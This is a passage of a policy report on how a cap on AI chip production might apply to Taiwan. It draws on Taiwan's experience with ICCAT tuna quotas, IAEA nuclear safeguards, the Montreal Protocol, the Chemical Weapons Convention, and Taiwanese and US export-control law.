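Only states and organisations of states, such as the European Union, can join the convention of the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT). Taiwan instead has "cooperating" status, which means it promises to follow the rules and receives a quota but has no vote. By 2019 it had taken part on these terms for more than 20 years, according to ICCAT's *Statement of Chinese Taipei on the Convention Amendment* (2019).

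In November 2019 ICCAT's members adopted the *Protocol to amend the International Convention for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas*, which would improve Taiwan's position. Like the Pacific annex, it would let Taiwan commit itself in writing and join in decisions. Under the protocol, members decide by a two-thirds majority if they cannot reach consensus, and a member can exempt itself from a measure by objecting on certain grounds, such as unjustified discrimination. Taiwan could vote and object in the same way, but it could not chair the commission or sit on its council.

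Taiwan would have weaker rights in a dispute than it has in the Pacific. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, a dispute involving Taiwan can go to arbitration only if both sides agree, so China could refuse.

Along with the amendment, the members also adopted a resolution stating that Taiwan is the only fishing entity that can ever qualify for the new category (ICCAT, 2019). The United States had proposed the first draft. One member, which ICCAT's report on the talks does not name, had no objection at that stage but needed its authorities' consent. The resolution probably reassured Beijing, as well as governments that worry about other unrecognised territories.

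The amendment is still not in force. It needs acceptance by three-quarters of the more than 50 parties, or about 40. By June 2026 only seven had accepted it, and ICCAT counted three more because they had joined the convention since 2019. Neither the United States nor China was among the ten. Objections to Taiwan may not be the main cause of the delay, because the amendment makes other changes, such as giving ICCAT power over sharks and rays.

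### How ICCAT cut Taiwan's quota

In 2004 ICCAT formally named Taiwan as a violator for catching too much bigeye tuna and for "laundering activities". Laundering means disguising the origin of a catch, for example by reporting Atlantic fish as coming from another ocean. A year later the commission found that the overfishing and laundering had continued and that Taiwan was failing to control its large longline vessels.

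ICCAT (2005) therefore set Taiwan's bigeye limit for 2006 at 4,600 tonnes. The normal limit was 14,900 tonnes, so this was a cut of 69%. Up to 60 vessels fishing for albacore, another tuna, could keep 1,300 tonnes of bigeye that they caught by accident. Only 15 vessels could fish for bigeye itself, with 220 tonnes each, under strict conditions:

- an observer had to monitor all of their fishing
- they had to visit Cape Town or Las Palmas every three months for inspection by Taiwanese and local officials
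- they had to report their catch to Taipei every day
- they could not transfer fish to other ships at sea

Taiwan also had to scrap 160 large vessels by the end of 2006, 40 more than it had already promised, and investigate the laundering. If it failed, ICCAT would decide whether to impose trade restrictions.

Taiwan's first reaction was hostile. In December 2005 Tsay Tzu-yaw, the official in charge of deep-sea fishing, told American diplomats that the sanctions were too severe, according to a US cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*. The diplomats urged Taiwan to stay in ICCAT and try to satisfy the commission. By September 2006 the commission's chairman, William Hogarth, was pleased with Taiwan's progress but would not predict how much of its quota Taiwan would get back, according to another cable republished by Scoop.

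In November 2006 the commission restored Taiwan's full quota of 14,900 tonnes. Taiwan had dismantled 160 vessels and recalled 34 from the Atlantic, according to a third cable on Scoop, and ICCAT (2006) accepted that it had met the conditions. Taiwanese officials told the Americans that the decision was unanimous, and acknowledged that the United States had helped broker it. If they were right, China, a member of ICCAT, did not oppose restoring the quota. Taiwan then sent 49 vessels to the Atlantic, although it could have sent 64, according to WikiLeaks' *Taiwan Regains ICCAT Fishing Quota*.

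This is good evidence that Taiwan can shrink an industry quickly while accepting foreign inspectors. It is weaker evidence that Taiwan would volunteer for a limit, because it acted under threat of trade restrictions. Illegal fishing by Taiwanese ships also continued. In 2015 the European Union formally warned Taiwan that it was doing too little about the problem, and withdrew the warning only in 2019, after Taiwan had passed a stricter law.

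Taiwan's Atlantic limit had since fallen to about 9,200 tonnes by 2024, according to ICCAT's *2025-2027 Bigeye catch limit suggested by China* (2024). China proposed raising it by 13%, to about 10,400 tonnes, and asked for the same percentage increase for itself. Beijing was evidently willing to negotiate over a table that listed Taiwan separately and to apply the same formula to both fleets. A rival draft from ICCAT (2024) gave Taiwan about 9,100 tonnes.

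That November, ICCAT approved a new table of limits totalling 73,011 tonnes for all fleets. Taiwan's limit was probably close to the two proposals. The allocations changed again in November 2026, when Belize obtained a larger one (Mattu, 2026, *More Tuna for Belize Under New Atlantic Agreement*).

### How far the comparison with chips holds

Chips should be easier to count than tuna, because TSMC's factories stay in one place, while fishing vessels are scattered across an ocean and can transfer their catch to other ships. But a chipmaker could also misreport its output, for example by recording AI chips as processors for ordinary servers, so inspectors would need to see production records as well as count wafers. The Pacific rule that allows a larger quota in return for monitoring would suit chips well, because it would give TSMC a commercial reason to let inspectors in.

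Taiwan's government could also divide a national total for AI chip production among its factories, as it divides its bluefin tuna quota among boats and once divided textile quotas among exporters.

Taiwan has much less reason to want a limit on chips than on fishing. A tuna fleet that overfishes eventually runs out of tuna, so even a selfish fleet owner can benefit from a limit that everyone obeys. But TSMC can make as many AI chips as it likes this year without reducing what it can make next year. A chip cap would lower the risk from frontier AI for the whole world, while Taiwan would bear much of the cost.

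Punishing Taiwan for breaking a chip cap would also be harder, because buyers have fewer alternatives to its chips than to its tuna. A 69% cut to Taiwan's Pacific limit would reduce the six fleets' combined limit by about 11%, and buyers could get tuna elsewhere. If Taiwan made, say, 90% of the world's AI chips, the same cut would remove 62% of the supply. Refusing to buy Taiwan's chips would hurt the buyers just as badly, so governments would need some other threat to enforce a cap.

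ICCAT began work on the Atlantic amendment in 2012, and 14 years later Taiwan still has no vote. In the Pacific, negotiators settled Taiwan's place while writing the original treaty, and Taiwan could take part in decisions from the commission's first year. Anyone drafting a treaty on chips would therefore do better to include a similar category for chip makers from the beginning.

Beijing's consent would be the hardest part of the fisheries arrangement to reproduce for chips. China accepted Taiwan in the fisheries bodies because the two fleets compete for the same fish, so a limit on Taiwan's catch leaves more for China's, and because the name and narrow scope of the arrangement required few concessions from Beijing. It might welcome a limit on Taiwan's chip output for similar reasons, since most of those chips go to American companies. But in return it would have to accept a limit on its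 own chipmakers while they are still trying to catch up, and give Taipei a say in a matter of far greater political importance than fishing.

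## Nuclear inspections and treaty rules applied to Taiwan from outside

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites every year, although Taiwan lost its membership in 1971. Taiwan also follows a treaty's limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, although it cannot join the treaty. Neither arrangement gives Taiwan a vote, so Beijing has to concede less than it would if Taiwan had a seat as a fishing entity. However, Taiwan had no part in writing the rules it follows under either arrangement.

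### How the inspections survived 1971

The IAEA uses accounting and inspections, called safeguards, to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards in Taiwan began with American exports under a 1955 agreement, which let the United States supply nuclear technology for peaceful use only. American officials did the first inspections. In 1964 the two governments handed this work to the IAEA in a three-way agreement. *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (IAEA, 1972) reproduces its replacement, which still applies.

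The three parties signed the replacement agreement on 6 December 1971, six weeks after Resolution 2758. Three days later the IAEA's board recognised Beijing as China's only representative, and Taiwan lost its place. The inspections continued because the agreement did not make them depend on Taiwan's membership. The agency has since treated its relations with the authorities in Taiwan as non-governmental. Beijing did not take up China's seat until 1984, when the inspections were already routine.

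The arrangement also survived when the United States switched recognition in 1979, because the Taiwan Relations Act kept earlier agreements with Taipei in force. A separate agreement covers a research reactor that Canada supplied. That agreement took effect on 13 October 1969, according to the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement* (1969).

### How the three-way agreement works

Under the 1971 agreement, safeguards follow whatever the United States supplies:

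1. The United States and Taiwan jointly notify the IAEA of a shipment, normally within two weeks of its arrival.
2. Within 30 days, the agency adds the items to an inventory or replies that it cannot yet apply safeguards to them.
3. Any facility that contains listed equipment or material goes on the inventory too, for as long as it does.
4. Plutonium made with listed items counts as listed from the moment it is produced. If the parties disagree about the amount, the agency's figure applies until they settle the matter.

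Taiwan may not use anything on the inventory for a military purpose. While the IAEA inspects an item, the United States suspends its own right to inspect it. If the agency can no longer inspect the item, it is removed from the inventory and the United States regains that right, so Taiwan cannot escape inspection by obstructing the agency.

Any party can leave on six months' notice, but safeguards continue on plutonium that Taiwan has already made. Any party can also take a dispute to binding arbitration. If another party refuses to name an arbitrator, the president of the International Court of Justice can appoint one.

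Other suppliers can use the same inventory. In 1980 West German companies wanted to work on Taiwanese reactors, and the IAEA told Bonn that German exports could be added to the American arrangement. West Germany would then not have needed its own safeguards treaty with a government it did not recognise. According to *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007), a collection of declassified American documents, Washington wanted each addition to require both American and Taiwanese approval.

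### The name, the extra measures and the latest finding

The IAEA calls the island "Taiwan, China" and excludes it from its count of states. The agency's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 191 states with safeguards agreements in force and adds Taiwan in a footnote. According to a second footnote, the names used imply no opinion on any territory's legal status. The agency's website lists the 1971 agreement under "China", although the government in Taipei signed it.

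Taiwan accepts more inspection than the 1971 agreement requires. In 1998 its nuclear regulator and the IAEA exchanged letters in which Taiwan accepted the measures of the Model Additional Protocol, according to the Nuclear Safety Commission's *IAEA* page. The protocol gives inspectors more information and access to more places, which helps them look for undeclared activities. Taiwan also accepts unannounced inspections, and has kept a nuclear expert at its office in Austria since 1995 to work with the agency.

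Inspections took 68 person-days in the first half of 2025, according to the Nuclear Safety Commission's *Nuclear Safeguards Implementation in Taiwan*. Much of that time was for spent fuel, which contains plutonium and needs checking long after a reactor closes. Inspectors spent two of the person-days on the old research reactor, which had been shut for 37 years.

In its statement for 2025, published in June 2026, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in 75 states remained in peaceful activities. A note extends this conclusion to Taiwan, according to a summary by Japan's nuclear regulator. Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission says Taiwan has received the same conclusion for 19 consecutive years.

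This is the agency's strongest finding. To reach it, the agency must find no sign that anyone has diverted declared material, misused a declared site or hidden material elsewhere. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024), the agency reaches it only for states that have both an additional protocol and a comprehensive agreement covering all their nuclear material. Taiwan's 1971 agreement is an older type that covers only listed items. The IAEA gives Taiwan the same finding on a different legal basis, probably because the list has in practice come to include all of Taiwan's nuclear material. Washington had demanded this broader coverage, among other things, after it suspected Taiwan of preparing to build a bomb.

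### The weapons programme that ended in 1988

Taiwan's Defence Ministry proposed in 1967 to acquire the means to make plutonium for weapons. The physicist Wu Ta-you persuaded President Chiang Kai-shek to reject the plan, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*. But Taiwan still bought a Canadian research reactor, which ran from April 1973. It was the same model India used to make plutonium for its first nuclear explosion in 1974, the Federation of American Scientists notes. The institute that ran the reactor shared a security perimeter with a military research institute.

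The CIA estimated in 1972 that the reactor could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year. To use the plutonium, Taiwan would first have to separate it from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing. American officials learned in 1973 that Taiwan had approached Belgian and French companies about a reprocessing plant. Taiwan's foreign minister assured them that the government had dropped the idea, but by 1976 they had evidence that it was trying again. Taiwan then promised in writing to stop all activities relating to reprocessing.

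In early 1977 an IAEA inspector appears to have told an American official that the reactor's fuel pond had an exit port that was not under safeguards. Someone could have removed used fuel through it unseen. By then the reactor had been running for nearly four years. The inspectors found no diversion and blamed a lack of Taiwanese cooperation more than the safeguards.

President Jimmy Carter's administration responded by demanding control over the direction of Taiwan's nuclear research. It wanted all present and future nuclear facilities covered by the safeguards terms of the US–Taiwan agreement, an end to work that could lead to weapons material, and the transfer of Taiwan's plutonium to the United States. Taiwan closed a laboratory that could handle plutonium and suspended the reactor.

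A year later, American inspectors found signs of a secret programme to enrich uranium, the other main route to a bomb. Chiang Ching-kuo, by then president, complained that Washington treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". He still promised that Taiwan would not develop nuclear weapons. That year the American embassy concluded that Taiwan was keeping the option open, according to the National Security Archive.

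The embassy was right. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a colonel and the deputy director of the nuclear institute, defected to the United States with his family while on holiday. Chang later described a weapons research project that planned to use Taiwanese fighter jets to carry the bomb, according to Taipei Times' *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China*. Soon after he left, American officials visited the institute and found a hot cell, a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material. Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium, but having the cell broke its earlier promises. Washington made Taiwan dismantle the cell and shut down the reactor, and had President Lee Teng-hui renounce nuclear weapons research in another memorandum.

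#### What the inspectors missed

IAEA inspectors helped to expose the programme, but the information that ended it came from a spy. In 1976 the head of the agency's safeguards division made discoveries that raised suspicions of secret reprocessing. The agency's job at the time, however, was to account for listed material and equipment. Designing a bomb requires neither, so inspectors could have accounted for all the plutonium and still missed the design work.

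The additional protocol would make a similar programme harder to hide today, because inspectors could visit more buildings and ask about research that involves no nuclear material. They could still miss computer files or a small design team.

#### What American pressure achieved

The United States stopped Taiwan from getting a nuclear bomb, but only after more than a decade and several broken promises. Burr finds that American officials confronted Taipei in 1976, 1977 and 1978, and sent their own inspection teams. An order from the president did not reliably stop scientists and officers who wanted to continue.

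Taiwan had strong reasons to give in. It relied on the United States for security and reactor fuel, and a 1978 American law allowed Washington to cut off nuclear exports if Taiwan violated safeguards. Burr also points out that Taiwan was then an authoritarian state, so its leaders could make concessions without regard to public opinion. A Taiwanese president who accepted limits on chip factories today would have to persuade an elected legislature.

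Chiang twice offered to let American scientists work in Taiwan long-term, at first at Taiwan's expense. In 1976 the American ambassador, Leonard Unger, worried that this would suggest dissatisfaction with the IAEA and preferred periodic visits. A resident expert might well have noticed the hot cell earlier.

### The nuclear agreement between AIT and TECRO

AIT and TECRO signed the current US–Taiwan nuclear agreement in December 2013, and it took effect on 22 June 2014. It replaced an agreement that the United States had made with Taipei when Washington still recognised the government there. Congress had time to review the new text and did not block it.

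Taiwan made a legally binding promise not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel on its territory. Most American nuclear agreements require only that the partner get consent before enriching or reprocessing American-supplied material. The United Arab Emirates had accepted a similar ban in 2009, and supporters of strict export rules call such a ban the "gold standard". Taiwan can still send its used fuel abroad for reprocessing, for example to France, with American consent.

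The 2013 agreement also supports the IAEA's inspections, because the 1971 safeguards agreement lasts as long as the US–Taiwan cooperation agreement or any agreement that replaces it. This let AIT and TECRO renew the basis for inspections without asking the IAEA's members to approve a new treaty with Taiwan. The two sides still meet regularly. They met in California in December 2024 to discuss civil nuclear cooperation, according to the Nuclear Safety Commission's *2024 Annual Report*, and the commission reports further talks in 2025 on safety regulation and civil nuclear research.

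This is good evidence that an agreement between the two offices can ban a whole industrial activity, but weaker evidence that Taiwan would accept a chip cap in the same form. In 2013 Taiwan had no commercial enrichment or reprocessing plants to close and bought its fuel abroad, whereas a chip cap would restrict its most valuable industry.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, most famously the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. Only states and regional organisations such as the European Union can join, so Taiwan could not.

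The negotiators worried that factories would move to countries outside the protocol. Under Article 4, members therefore had to restrict trade with non-parties, in stages:

| Date | Measure against non-parties |
|---|---|
| 1 January 1990 | Members ban imports of CFCs and halons from them |
| 1 January 1993 | Members ban exports of these chemicals to them |
| May 1993 | Members that have not objected ban imports of listed products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners |
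| By 1 January 1994 | Members decide whether to restrict products made with the chemicals but not containing them |

The last measure could have hurt Taiwan the most. Electronics makers cleaned circuit boards with a CFC solvent, so a ban could have covered much of what Taiwan exported. The members decided in 1993 that a ban was not feasible, since nobody could tell from a finished circuit board how the factory had cleaned it. But Taiwan could not have known they would decide this when it began cutting its CFC use.

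Article 4's eighth paragraph let members keep trading with a non-party if a meeting of the parties found that it fully complied with the limits and had submitted data to prove it. To match the limits, the island's environmental regulator used its powers under Taiwan's Air Pollution Control Act to license the chemicals and divide quotas among companies. Taiwan followed the timetable for developed countries and ended ordinary CFC consumption in 1996, while China, which joined as a developing country, had until 2010.

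#### Who judged Taiwan's compliance

The protocol's members appear never to have formally found Taiwan compliant. The exemption is for a "State not party", so using it for Taiwan would have started an argument with Beijing. Taiwan collected and published figures on its own consumption, and its trading partners had to decide for themselves how to treat it. The United States avoided the problem by stating in a footnote to its ozone regulations that Taiwan is not a "foreign state", so the American ban on trade with foreign states outside the protocol does not apply to it.

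This solution was convenient, but nobody outside Taiwan had to verify its figures. That was tolerable for ozone because Taiwan used a small share of the world's CFCs and substitutes soon became available. But a mistake in Taiwan's figures for AI chips could undo a large part of a global cap.

The same pressure is likely to return under the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which extends the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These powerful greenhouse gases are used mainly as coolants, but chip factories also use some of them to etch circuits. Members must ban trade in HFCs with non-parties from 2033, which gives Taiwan a reason to match these limits too.

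### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, also uses trade bans against outsiders. It sorts chemicals into three schedules by the danger they pose and how widely industry uses them:

- Schedule 1 covers nerve agents and other weapons with few peaceful uses. Members may transfer them only to each other.
- Schedule 2 covers chemicals such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of some inks and of mustard gas. Members have had to stop trading them with non-parties since 29 April 2000.
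- Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, an ingredient of plastics. Members may export them to a non-party if it certifies that the use is peaceful.

Taiwan has a large chemical industry and cannot join the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the treaty's Schedule 2 ban can cut its companies off from suppliers and customers. The loss has probably been small, because the chemicals with the largest markets are in Schedule 3 or on no schedule at all. It is unclear how strictly each exporting country has applied the ban to Taiwan.

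Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the convention has no exemption for non-members that comply with its rules. Taiwan controls exports of the listed chemicals under its own trade law, but it cannot regain the lost trade by doing so.

Taiwan also cannot prove its compliance by inviting inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspects factories that member states declare. Beijing is a member and claims Taiwan, but it cannot declare factories it has no power to enter. Under Article IX, a member can demand a surprise inspection anywhere under another member's jurisdiction or control. If a government suspected a plant in Taiwan, it would have to send its demand to Beijing, which could not give inspectors access.

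The convention provides for investigating alleged chemical attacks in territory that no member controls, in cooperation with the UN Secretary-General. This provision could apply after an attack in Taiwan, but it doesn't allow routine factory visits.

### Why the results differ

The three regimes gave Taiwan different reasons to comply and different ways to prove that it had done so.

| Regime | Source of pressure | Who certifies compliance | What Beijing has to accept |
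|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | The United States, through security, fuel and exports | The IAEA, every year | Inspectors dealing with Taipei, under the name "Taiwan, China" |
| Montreal Protocol | Members' trade bans | Nobody formally; Taiwan publishes its own figures | Other members continuing to trade with Taiwan |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Members' trade bans | Nobody | Inspectors dealing with Taipei, which the convention does not provide for |

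In the nuclear case, the one powerful sponsor was the United States, which was seeking better relations with Beijing in the 1970s. A Taiwanese bomb would have wrecked that effort. Beijing had an even stronger interest in keeping nuclear weapons out of Taiwan, which probably explains why it has tolerated the inspections since it joined the agency.

No government has had a comparable reason to get chemical weapons inspectors into Taiwan. A government that wanted them there would have needed to raise Taiwan's position while governments were still writing the Chemical Weapons Convention. Nuclear inspections, however, were already under way when Taiwan lost its seat, so the IAEA only had to continue them.

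### What could apply to chip factories

A limit on AI chip production could copy the nuclear rule that supplied equipment is subject to inspection. TSMC makes its most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML produces. The Netherlands could allow further sales on condition that each machine is listed in an inventory and that inspectors count the AI chips made with it. The sale would be the legal basis for inspection, so nobody would have to decide whether Taiwan is a state.

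Conditions on new sales would not automatically cover machines that TSMC already owns. But those machines need spare parts and regular servicing, so the suppliers would still have leverage. Supplying governments could also copy the American fallback right, which would let them send their own inspectors if an international inspectorate lost access.

Many of the IAEA's methods depend on nuclear material, though. Physicists can estimate how much plutonium a reactor has made from its operating history, and traces of dust can reveal enrichment or reprocessing that ended years ago. Chips leave no such trace, so inspectors would rely much more on a factory's designs and production records.

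The IAEA also has no mandate over chips. It verifies that Taiwan makes no nuclear weapons, but has never limited how much electricity Taiwan's reactors could generate. The Montreal Protocol is closer to a chip cap because it limits the quantity of a legal product and lets each government divide its quota. The best model for a chip cap would combine quantity limits like the Montreal Protocol's with inspections like the IAEA's.

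Taiwan would worry more about those inspectors in a chip factory than in a power station, because TSMC's manufacturing methods are very valuable to Chinese competitors. Governments can refuse individual IAEA inspectors, and Taiwan could ask for the same right to keep out Chinese nationals. But governments can also use this right to obstruct inspections. In 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors, and the IAEA reported that this seriously affected its work at the country's enrichment plants.

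## Which laws can limit output from Taiwan's chip factories

No Taiwanese statute clearly lets the government cap how many chips a factory makes. The closest substitute is its power to control exports, because Taiwan exports nearly all the AI chips it produces. The United States can also regulate the factories without Taiwan's consent, because they use American technology and make most of their AI chips for American companies. It has used that power to decide who gets the chips, but never to limit how many are made.

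### Taiwan's export licences

The main law is the *Foreign Trade Act* (2019), published by Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs. Exports are allowed by default, but the ministry can restrict them for reasons such as defence, public security or an international agreement. Under Article 13, a company needs a permit to export "strategic high-tech goods". It must truthfully declare the buyer and intended use, and cannot change either without permission.

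Whether a shipment needs a permit depends on the product and the buyer. The Taipei Times reported that in November 2025 the ministry proposed adding 18 products to its control list, including advanced chipmaking equipment and quantum computers. Its list of controlled buyers grew by 601 names in June 2025, to 10,844, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025). Taiwanese companies now need approval to export anything to Huawei or SMIC. TSMC had already stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of American rules, so the listing probably changed its sales little. The listing did give Taiwan's government its own legal basis for refusing such exports.

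Controls have been weaker on AI chips sold to other Chinese buyers. Taiwan's special restrictions on China cover 12 categories of chipmaking equipment, according to IEA's *Strategic High-tech Commodities*. In June 2026, exporting AI chips to China without authorisation was still not a crime in Taiwan, according to a Bloomberg report in Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026).

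That probably explains why prosecutors have relied on charges of false paperwork. In August they charged nine people, including employees of Nvidia and the server maker Super Micro, over 74 servers with Nvidia chips that went to China through Japan and Indonesia. Customs officers seized another 56 servers before they left the country (Stan, 2026, *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers*).

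The government has been moving towards stricter rules. In June it was considering controls on AI chips above a set level of computing power (TechNews, 2026). *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that by November the ministry planned to align Taiwan's rules with the American foreign direct product rule. On 6 December the ministry said it was studying wider controls and discussing them with companies. A threshold based on computing power would help with a chip cap, because officials would already have a legal definition of an AI chip and experience of checking shipments against it.

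Taiwan's leaders were uncomfortable about restricting the chip industry even to curb AI chip sales to China, according to *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (The Business Times, 2026). But they have been willing to restrict chip exports over a diplomatic dispute. In September 2025, Taiwan announced that 47 products, including chips, would need approval before being exported to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's offices there (*Taiwan announces tech export rules over South Africa office dispute*, Focus Taiwan, 2025).

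### An export quota in place of a production cap

The Foreign Trade Act already gives the government most of what it would need to limit how many AI chips leave Taiwan. Article 6 lets the ministry suspend exports or take "other necessary measures" when an international agreement or international cooperation requires it. If the ministry acts on the article's other grounds, such as a shortage, it must also show a threat to Taiwan's economy and trade, but it does not have to do so when carrying out an agreement. The ministry's *Enforcement Rules of the Foreign Trade Act* (2023) allow the measures to include limits on quantity. Ministers must submit the measures within a month to the legislature for ratification.

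Article 16 provides for export quotas to carry out agreements. The trade administration can allocate the quotas itself or auction them. Companies that export under a quota have to keep production records and cooperate with inspections. The administration can also delegate trade matters to the authorities that run the science parks, where TSMC has many of its factories.

Under the rules, an agreement can be one that a multilateral organisation adopts without Taiwan, as long as countries generally recognise and follow it. A widely accepted chip treaty could therefore let the ministry limit exports even if Taiwan had not signed it. A deal among a few chipmaking countries might not qualify, so an agreement between AIT and TECRO would be a safer basis.

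An export quota would still not cover chips that stay in Taiwan. TSMC could stockpile them, or sell them to data centres on the island that rent computing power to customers abroad. Chipmakers could also argue in court that legislators wrote Article 16 to manage trade, as with the old textile quotas, not to shrink an industry.

Other laws affect the factories indirectly, through permits for land, water, electricity and pollution. But an official who refused a water permit to enforce a chip cap would be using the permit power for a purpose the legislature did not intend. Taiwan could use its air pollution law to divide CFC quotas because CFCs are pollutants, but AI chips are not pollutants.

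### What a law on production would need

A production cap would need a new statute, since the AI Basic Act has no rules on chips. Article 15 of Taiwan's constitution protects the rights to work and property, and the Judicial Yuan's justices held in Interpretation No. 514 (2000) that this includes the freedom to run a business. Article 23 lets the legislature restrict these rights when necessary to protect other people's freedoms, avert an imminent crisis, maintain social order or advance public welfare.

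The courts test whether a restriction helps achieve its aim, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the harm is out of proportion to the benefit. Reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe would easily count as public welfare, but the rest of the test would be harder:

- **Effectiveness.** If Taiwan limited production alone, TSMC could argue that factories elsewhere would make the missing chips. An international cap that covered the other main producers would largely answer this argument.
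- **Milder measures.** TSMC could propose safety tests for AI models or stricter checks on buyers. The government would need evidence that these were not enough.
- **Proportion.** A cap that slowed the industry's growth would be easier to defend than one that left existing factories idle.

The government might also have to compensate chipmakers. In Interpretation No. 400 (1996), a case about private land used as a public road, the justices held that owners who make a special sacrifice for the public should be compensated. It is uncertain how far this would apply to lost chip sales, but offering compensation would make a cap easier to defend.

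The statute itself would have to set out the main terms, such as which chips it covers, who sets the ceiling and what the penalties are. The legislature could leave technical details to a ministry if it clearly defined the purpose and scope of the ministry's power.

The president can act faster in a crisis by issuing an emergency decree with the cabinet's approval. The decree must go to the legislature within ten days, and it lapses if legislators reject it. President Lee Teng-hui used this power after the 1999 earthquake. A decree might support a short halt in production after an AI disaster, but it would be a poor basis for a cap meant to last for years.

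### Limits on moving production abroad

Taiwan has more direct power over where its companies build factories. According to *Corporate Double Exposure* (Lee, 2025), 2025 amendments to the Statute for Industrial Innovation let the economics ministry refuse a large overseas investment that would harm the national interest or economic development, or affect Taiwan's compliance with international agreements. If Taiwan joined an agreement to cap chip production, the ministry could therefore stop TSMC from funding a foreign factory meant to avoid the cap.

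By September 2026 the ministry had approved $44 billion of TSMC's American investment since December 2020, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020* (2026). The ministry had not yet approved the other five-sixths or so of the planned $265 billion, and might still be able to refuse it. But refusing would damage relations with Washington, to which Taiwan has promised more investment.

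The government also limits which technology may go abroad. The N-1 rule, as officials called it, required a company's overseas factories to be at least one process generation behind its best in Taiwan. A stricter N-2 rule requires a gap of two generations, Tom's Hardware reported. Zuhair wrote in *TSMC and Taiwan to Pour $500 Billion Into U.S. Chipmaking* that the N-2 rule was still in effect after the January 2026 trade deal. How much the rule restricts TSMC depends on what counts as a generation.

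The rule does not limit volume. About 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and below will be in Arizona once it finishes the fabs it has announced there, according to the City of Phoenix. TSMC can build that much abroad and still comply, as long as it has moved on to newer processes in Taiwan by then.

### How American law reaches TSMC

For an AI chip, the foreign direct product rule works like this:

1. A factory in Taiwan makes the chip with American software or technology, or with equipment that is itself based on American technology. Every leading-edge factory does.
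2. The chip is powerful enough to meet the American definition of an advanced computing chip.
3. The chip then falls under American export law, even if it never enters the United States.
4. If the destination, buyer or use is restricted, the seller needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce.

A company that sells without a licence risks heavy fines and could lose access to American technology, which would hurt TSMC far more than losing almost any customer.

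#### TSMC and Huawei

Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer in 2019 and provided about 14% of its revenue. In May 2020 the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei had designed. TSMC immediately stopped accepting new orders from Huawei and said it would ship nothing to the company after mid-September, although Taiwan's law did not require this.

In 2024 researchers took apart a Huawei AI processor and found silicon that TSMC had made, apparently for another Chinese company. That November, Reuters reported that the US government had ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with AI chips made at 7 nm or below.

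BIS then made chip factories do more of the checking. Since January 2025, a factory has had to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless an approved designer vouches for it or the factory can show otherwise. A November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to overcome this presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). These checks would be useful for a cap because they already require TSMC to distinguish AI chips from other advanced chips.

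#### The rules of November 2026

The new rule took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. It also restores earlier requirements for other countries. BIS cited the risk that buyers in the five countries would pass the chips on.

It also covers data centres anywhere that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100, the company's flagship AI chip in 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. A cap could use this existing BIS unit to limit computing power instead of the number of chips.

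### American designers and imported equipment

Washington can also act through the American companies that design most AI chips. A week after the November rule took effect, Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). In December Nvidia said it was re-examining some shipments in Taiwan. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had asked server makers there to pause deliveries, but two of the companies named, Asus and Compal, said their operations were normal (Stan).

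If the US government limited how many AI chips Nvidia, Google and Amazon could order, TSMC's output would fall without any action by Taipei. But export law does not clearly give the government that power, because the foreign direct product rule applies to shipments between foreign countries, and a chip shipped from Taiwan to the United States is an import. American companies are the largest buyers of AI chips, so a limit that left out their US data centres would miss much of the market. Congress would probably have to pass a new law.

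Restricting equipment is a cruder way to apply pressure. TSMC relies on suppliers including Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and ASML in the Netherlands. If their governments blocked sales of new machines, TSMC's growth would slow. If they also blocked spare parts and servicing, its existing production would eventually fall. But the same machines make processors for phones and ordinary computers, so the restrictions would do harm well beyond the AI industry.

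### Why an export control is not a cap

An export control restricts who can receive chips, but it may not reduce how many are made. In a hypothetical example, the world's factories can make 10 million AI chips a year. Chinese companies buy 2 million, and other buyers get the remaining 8 million but want 11 million. If governments ban sales to China, the other buyers take all 10 million. Output falls only if the permitted buyers do not want the extra chips.

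Something similar happened after TSMC dropped Huawei. TSMC's revenue rose by about 25% in 2020, in Taiwan dollars, because other customers wanted the capacity. Total output can rise in the long run if the excluded country builds more factories of its own, as China has tried to do.

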